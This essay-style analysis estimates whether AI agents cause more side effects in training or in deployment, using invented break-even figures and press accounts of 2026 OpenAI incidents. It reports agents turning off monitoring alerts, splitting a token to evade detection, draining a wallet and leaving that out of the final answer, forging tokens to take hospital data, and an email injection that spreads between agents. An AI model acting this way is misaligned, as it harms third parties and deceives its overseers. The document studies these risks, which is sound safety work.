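In deployment, an episode is one session, from a person's request to the agent's final answer.

### The break-even point

Suppose a developer runs 50 million training episodes in a year, and its customers run one billion sessions, all of which can reach real systems. Among training episodes that can reach real systems, one in 100,000 causes a side effect. Among customer sessions, one in 10 million does, a rate 100 times lower. These numbers are all invented. The table shows how the comparison between training and deployment depends on how many training episodes can reach real systems.

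| Training episodes that can reach a real system | Side effects in training | Side effects in deployment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 100 | Deployment causes four times as many |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| 50% | 250 | 100 | Training causes two and a half times as many |

The break-even exposure follows from two ratios:

break-even training exposure = deployed exposure × (deployed sessions ÷ training episodes) ÷ (training rate ÷ deployed rate)

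In the example, this is 100% × 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. The next table varies both ratios and keeps deployed exposure at 100%. "Impossible" means training would cause fewer side effects than deployment even if every training episode could reach a real system.

| Deployed sessions per training episode | Training rate 10 times the deployed rate | Training rate 100 times the deployed rate | Training rate 1,000 times the deployed rate |
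|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20 | Impossible | 20% | 2% |
| 200 | Impossible | Impossible | 20% |

An error of a factor of ten in either ratio can reverse the answer.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a side effect. A deployed coding agent that deletes a customer's only copy of a file does harm without leaving its environment, while the same command in training would usually delete a disposable copy. The example treats every deployed session as exposed, so it includes damage to customers' own files. If we counted only effects on third parties, and only a tenth of deployed sessions could cause them, the break-even exposure would fall from 20% to 2%.

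### How many sessions deployed agents run

OpenAI has a system that monitors the coding agents its own staff use. In its first five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of internal trajectories, according to Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol y GPT-6) desactivaron*. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts that called for human review, and none triggered an alert at the most serious level.

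If "tens of millions" means 20 million, OpenAI's staff generate about 48 million trajectories a year, close to the 50 million training episodes in the example. Customers would have to run about 20 times as many as staff for the total to reach one billion. That is plausible because OpenAI has far more customers than staff, although a typical customer probably uses agents less than an engineer at an AI company.

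A thousand alerts in 20 million trajectories is one per 20,000, but this is not the rate of side effects, because some alerts may concern misbehaviour that affected nobody else and the monitor may have missed real side effects. Agents can also interfere with the count. In October, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened and turned off monitoring alerts during two internal coding tasks.

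The absence of alerts at the most serious level is only partly reassuring. Even if the monitor missed nothing, by the rule of three, 20 million trajectories without such an alert are compatible with a rate as high as one in 6.7 million. At that rate, one billion customer sessions would include 150 such cases.

### The hundredfold reduction

The best available evidence on the ratio between side-effect rates in training and deployment comes from an evaluation that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. It measures how readily a model compromises systems outside its assigned scope while working on ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation in which the break-in happened. OpenAI found that with the production harness and system prompt of either ChatGPT or Codex, its coding agent, this tendency could fall to less than 1% of its level with the lighter, generic prompts that OpenAI gives to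 research models.

This is only weak evidence for the ratio of 100 in the example. OpenAI describes the Codex experiments as preliminary and reports the reduction without the underlying rates or the number of attempts. "Can drop" may also refer to the largest reduction OpenAI saw rather than the average.

The number of attempts matters because few compromises occur when a safeguard works, which makes its effect hard to estimate precisely. Suppose the baseline rate was 10% and OpenAI saw one compromise in 1,000 attempts with the production harness. The estimated reduction would be 100-fold, but the 95% interval would run from about 18-fold to 4,000-fold. If the true reduction were 18-fold, training in the example could not cause as many side effects as deployment, even if every episode were exposed.

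ExploitGym is also an unusual test, in which many of the compromises were probably deliberate shortcuts. A system prompt that tells the model to stay within bounds addresses those directly. It may do less to prevent mistakes, such as mistyping a file path or misunderstanding which account a customer meant. If half the side effects in ordinary office work came from such mistakes and the prompt did not affect them, it could at most halve the total.

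The tests compared harnesses and prompts, but training and deployment also differ in other ways. For example, OpenAI uses classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests from customers. In Codex, it offers and recommends an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines actions that need elevated permissions and blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined from the break-in. These safeguards could make the real ratio larger than 100.

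However, these safeguards protect only the sessions that use them. If one deployed session in ten ran without the production harness, and harmful actions occurred in those sessions at the same rate as in training, the average reduction would be about ninefold instead of 100-fold. When OpenAI paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards, the blogger thezvi welcomed them but objected that a model that circumvents its restrictions whenever it can is still misaligned.

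### People in the loop, and people who interfere

A person waiting for an answer can notice odd behaviour and stop it. On 27 May, a researcher at OpenAI was using an internal model on a mathematical proof when the model proposed borrowing material from another team's projects. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* reports that the researcher told it to solve the problem locally, and the model agreed. It later split a GitHub access token into pieces to avoid automatic detection, put them into a program and sent the program to a public repository. The researcher noticed before OpenAI's monitor flagged the episode.

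On 20 September, an agent in a training run contacted a public chatbot while no user was waiting for it. The monitor flagged it after about 15 minutes and a researcher began to investigate three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours in all. These two cases can't establish a general difference in response time. The first case also shows the limits of supervision, since an explicit instruction from a person did not stop the model.

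Users may not notice a side effect if the agent leaves it out of its answer. On 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family had to update a cryptocurrency trading application and publish programs on a test network, but had no funded wallet to pay the fees. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios y gastaron fondos* (2026) describes how the model rebuilt accounts from publicly known recovery phrases and checked 362 addresses until it found one with enough money. A customer could have supplied a wallet if the model had asked. The final answer left out where the money had come from, so a customer who read only that answer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

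*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which reasoning models look for signs of misbehaviour in users' responses to a model. Sheahan argues that some failures emerge only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. A low rate of misbehaviour on training tasks therefore does not guarantee a low rate on customers' requests.

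Deployment also carries risks from people that training mostly lacks. A customer may deliberately use an agent to attack somebody, but this does not count as an unintended action if the agent did what its user wanted. Harm does count as unintended if the agent was following an outsider's instructions that the user knew nothing about. Playtech describes a scenario that OpenAI studied in which an email contains hidden instructions for any AI agent that processes it, and the instructions can spread from one agent to another. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated environments. If such a message did spread among deployed agents, it would cause side effects for many customers at once, much as a faulty shared service causes many side effects in training.

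### Exposure before and after the summer of 2026

Exposure in training may have been above or below the break-even point, depending on the developer and the kind of connection. Live search tasks made up 59% of the agent tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2. At 59% exposure, training in the example would cause 295 side effects, almost three times the 100 from deployment. But if the limits of a search tool made side effects a tenth as common in these episodes as in other exposed ones, training would cause only about 30.

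Accidental exposure depends on how long a flaw stays open. Agents at OpenAI had a working route to the internet through the internal package store by 26 May, and the company took the store offline 40 days later, on 5 July. If all training episodes in those 40 days could have used the route and none could during the rest of the year, average exposure for the year would have been about 11%. In the example, deployment would still cause about 1.8 times as many side effects as training. The true exposure could have been higher, because other workloads had web access by design, or lower, because some containers may not have been able to use the route.

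OpenAI says it has since blocked models from "accessing the live internet during training or evaluation", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). If the block always worked, models would have no internet access during training, and almost all new side effects on outside organisations would come from deployment. But OpenAI had already strengthened its isolation before the escape of 20 September, which is a reason to doubt that any block always works. OpenAI responded to that escape by adding two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the agent's query.

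Whether training causes more side effects than deployment can change from one year to the next. A developer can limit agents' access to real systems during training without making its current product less useful, although it may then need another way to train models for the live web. Limiting access in deployment would make the product less useful, because customers use agents to act on their files and accounts.

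### Recorded incidents by setting

Published incidents offer a second way to compare the settings. METR's database, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 cases in June 2026 in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. It leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The cases came from three kinds of source:

- 18 from METR's own evaluations of models that developers had shared with it
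- 24 from public documents, of which 21 were in Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it issues with new models) and three in a blog post by OpenAI
- two that companies had shared anonymously

METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened during real use, but it does not separate use by customers from use by the developers' own staff. The database also has no separate category for training, so it cannot be used to determine whether training causes more incidents than deployment.

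The counts of 18 and 24 also do not show how real use compares with evaluation. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its evaluations to be cheating, but included in the database only those it found most interesting after a quick review. Many incidents in the database would not count as side effects, since an agent can deceive its user without affecting anything outside its environment.

OpenAI's published reports have the opposite emphasis. The company launched a voluntary scheme in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports. By mid-October, Forlini counted 19 reports. News coverage describes at least 14 of them in enough detail to try to tally them.

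| Setting | Reports | Cases | Clearly affected a system outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 | Two kinds of notes that models left for themselves; package-store messages; public chatbot; hospital data | 2 |
| Evaluation or testing | 3 | Files uploaded for citations; cryptocurrency wallet; an AI grader's fraudulent reports | 2 |
| Simulated training and evaluation | 1 | Self-spreading email instructions | 0 |
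| Internal use | 1 | GitHub token | 1 |
| Customer use | 0 | None identified | 0 |
| Unclear | 4 | Exposed key used to seek earnings figures; shared workbook; research dashboard; internet access from an isolated environment | 4 |

Of the nine cases that clearly affected an outside system, two happened in training and another four may have. The classification is uncertain because journalists use "testing" loosely. Infobae applies the word to all the June incidents it covers, including the hospital case, which happened during reinforcement learning. The dashboard case is also ambiguous, because OpenAI found it in old training logs but Infobae calls part of it a second evaluation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one of the file uploads, from October 2025, as part of a test of the model's ability to cite public data.

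The comparison depends largely on whether we group evaluation with training. The Hugging Face break-in and the break-ins that Anthropic found in its logs all happened during evaluations, and Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed a break-in during testing before release. The 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute reported also happened during evaluations. OpenAI says that two of them involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another laboratory's models. Grouping evaluation with training would strengthen the case that development causes more serious incidents than deployment. It would not support the narrower claim about training alone, because evaluators often deliberately switch off safeguards and ask models to attack something.

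### Why published counts mislead

Developers can search their own training logs, but they may not learn of a side effect in a customer's session unless the customer notices and reports it. They may also have less freedom to read customers' records. Suppose a log search finds 80% of side effects in training and customers report 5% of those in deployment. In the example with 5% training exposure, training causes 25 side effects and deployment causes 100. The published counts would be 20 for training and five for deployment, so training would appear to cause four times as many side effects as deployment, although it actually caused a quarter as many.

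OpenAI found several of the incidents it reported only by searching old logs. It found the hospital and dashboard cases on 13 August, about two months after they happened, by rerunning its monitor on stored training records. Forlini reports that OpenAI disclosed four incidents in mid-October and had learned of three of them only in August or September. An equally thorough search of customers' sessions might find many more cases in deployment or confirm that they are rare.

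Developers' monitors also miss cases before release. None caught the edits to the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. Fortune describes other sites where outsiders found traces of agents, including a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki with close to 30 edits and a university's public statistics page that recorded tens of thousands of agents' requests for a single address. These traces were public, and side effects inside a customer's private account would be much harder for outsiders to find.

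OpenAI prioritises reports of new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). An accidental deletion of a customer's file would probably meet none of these criteria if the same thing had already happened many times. OpenAI warned, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, that its reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

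One published incident can also cover hundreds of episodes, as the Hugging Face break-in did. If a developer groups all training episodes with the same cause into one report but receives a separate complaint from each customer, deployment will appear to cause more incidents even if the number of episodes is the same.

A legal duty to report AI incidents could make the figures for training and deployment more comparable. According to Financiarul, a Romanian news site, the UK government is considering whether to use a cybersecurity bill to require such reports. The rule would help only if it covered training as well as products and required reports to include the number of episodes as well as the number of incidents.

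### Number and severity

Deployment can cause more harm than training even if it has fewer side effects. At 50% training exposure, the example has 250 side effects in training and 100 in deployment. If the average side effect in deployment did ten times as much damage as the average one in training, because customers give agents access to important files and accounts, deployment would cause four times as much harm in total.

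A few severe incidents can also outweigh many minor ones, even though a count could treat each as one incident. Around the time of the Hugging Face break-in, agents got into OpenAI's own systems, where Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. The model that used somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet spent tokens with no real monetary value.

OpenAI marked two of the four reports from mid-October as critical. In one, an agent in training had to retrieve a year of hospital-bed statistics from a government website. After the site refused access, the agent downloaded server configuration files, used a secret key from them to forge access tokens, and took 24 years of data. It also retrieved more than 1,000 account records with email addresses. In the other report, an agent looking for publicly available numbers on a research organisation's dashboard used exposed credentials to enter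 internal systems and changed a setting in the search service. It later downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data, although the task required only five numbers.

These cases show that ordinary research tasks can lead to serious intrusions before a model's release, but not that intrusions are more common or more severe then than in deployment. OpenAI's reports include no customer cases to compare them with. OpenAI's internal coding monitor raised no alerts at its most serious level in its first five months, but its severity scale may differ from the one OpenAI uses for published reports, so a "critical" report and a less serious monitoring alert could describe similar behaviour.

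The kind of system an agent enters doesn't reliably show how much harm it does there. Financiarul reports that after the intrusion into Australia's Medicare, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, cited the Australian government as saying there was no known access to personal medical records.

Training and deployment also differ in who bears the harm. Customers can limit a deployed agent's permissions, keep backups or stop using it, although their agents can still affect people who never chose to use them. The government website and the research organisation had no part in OpenAI's work and no chance to guard against a particular training run. A developer could therefore reasonably hold training to a stricter limit, even if its deployed agents caused more side effects in total.
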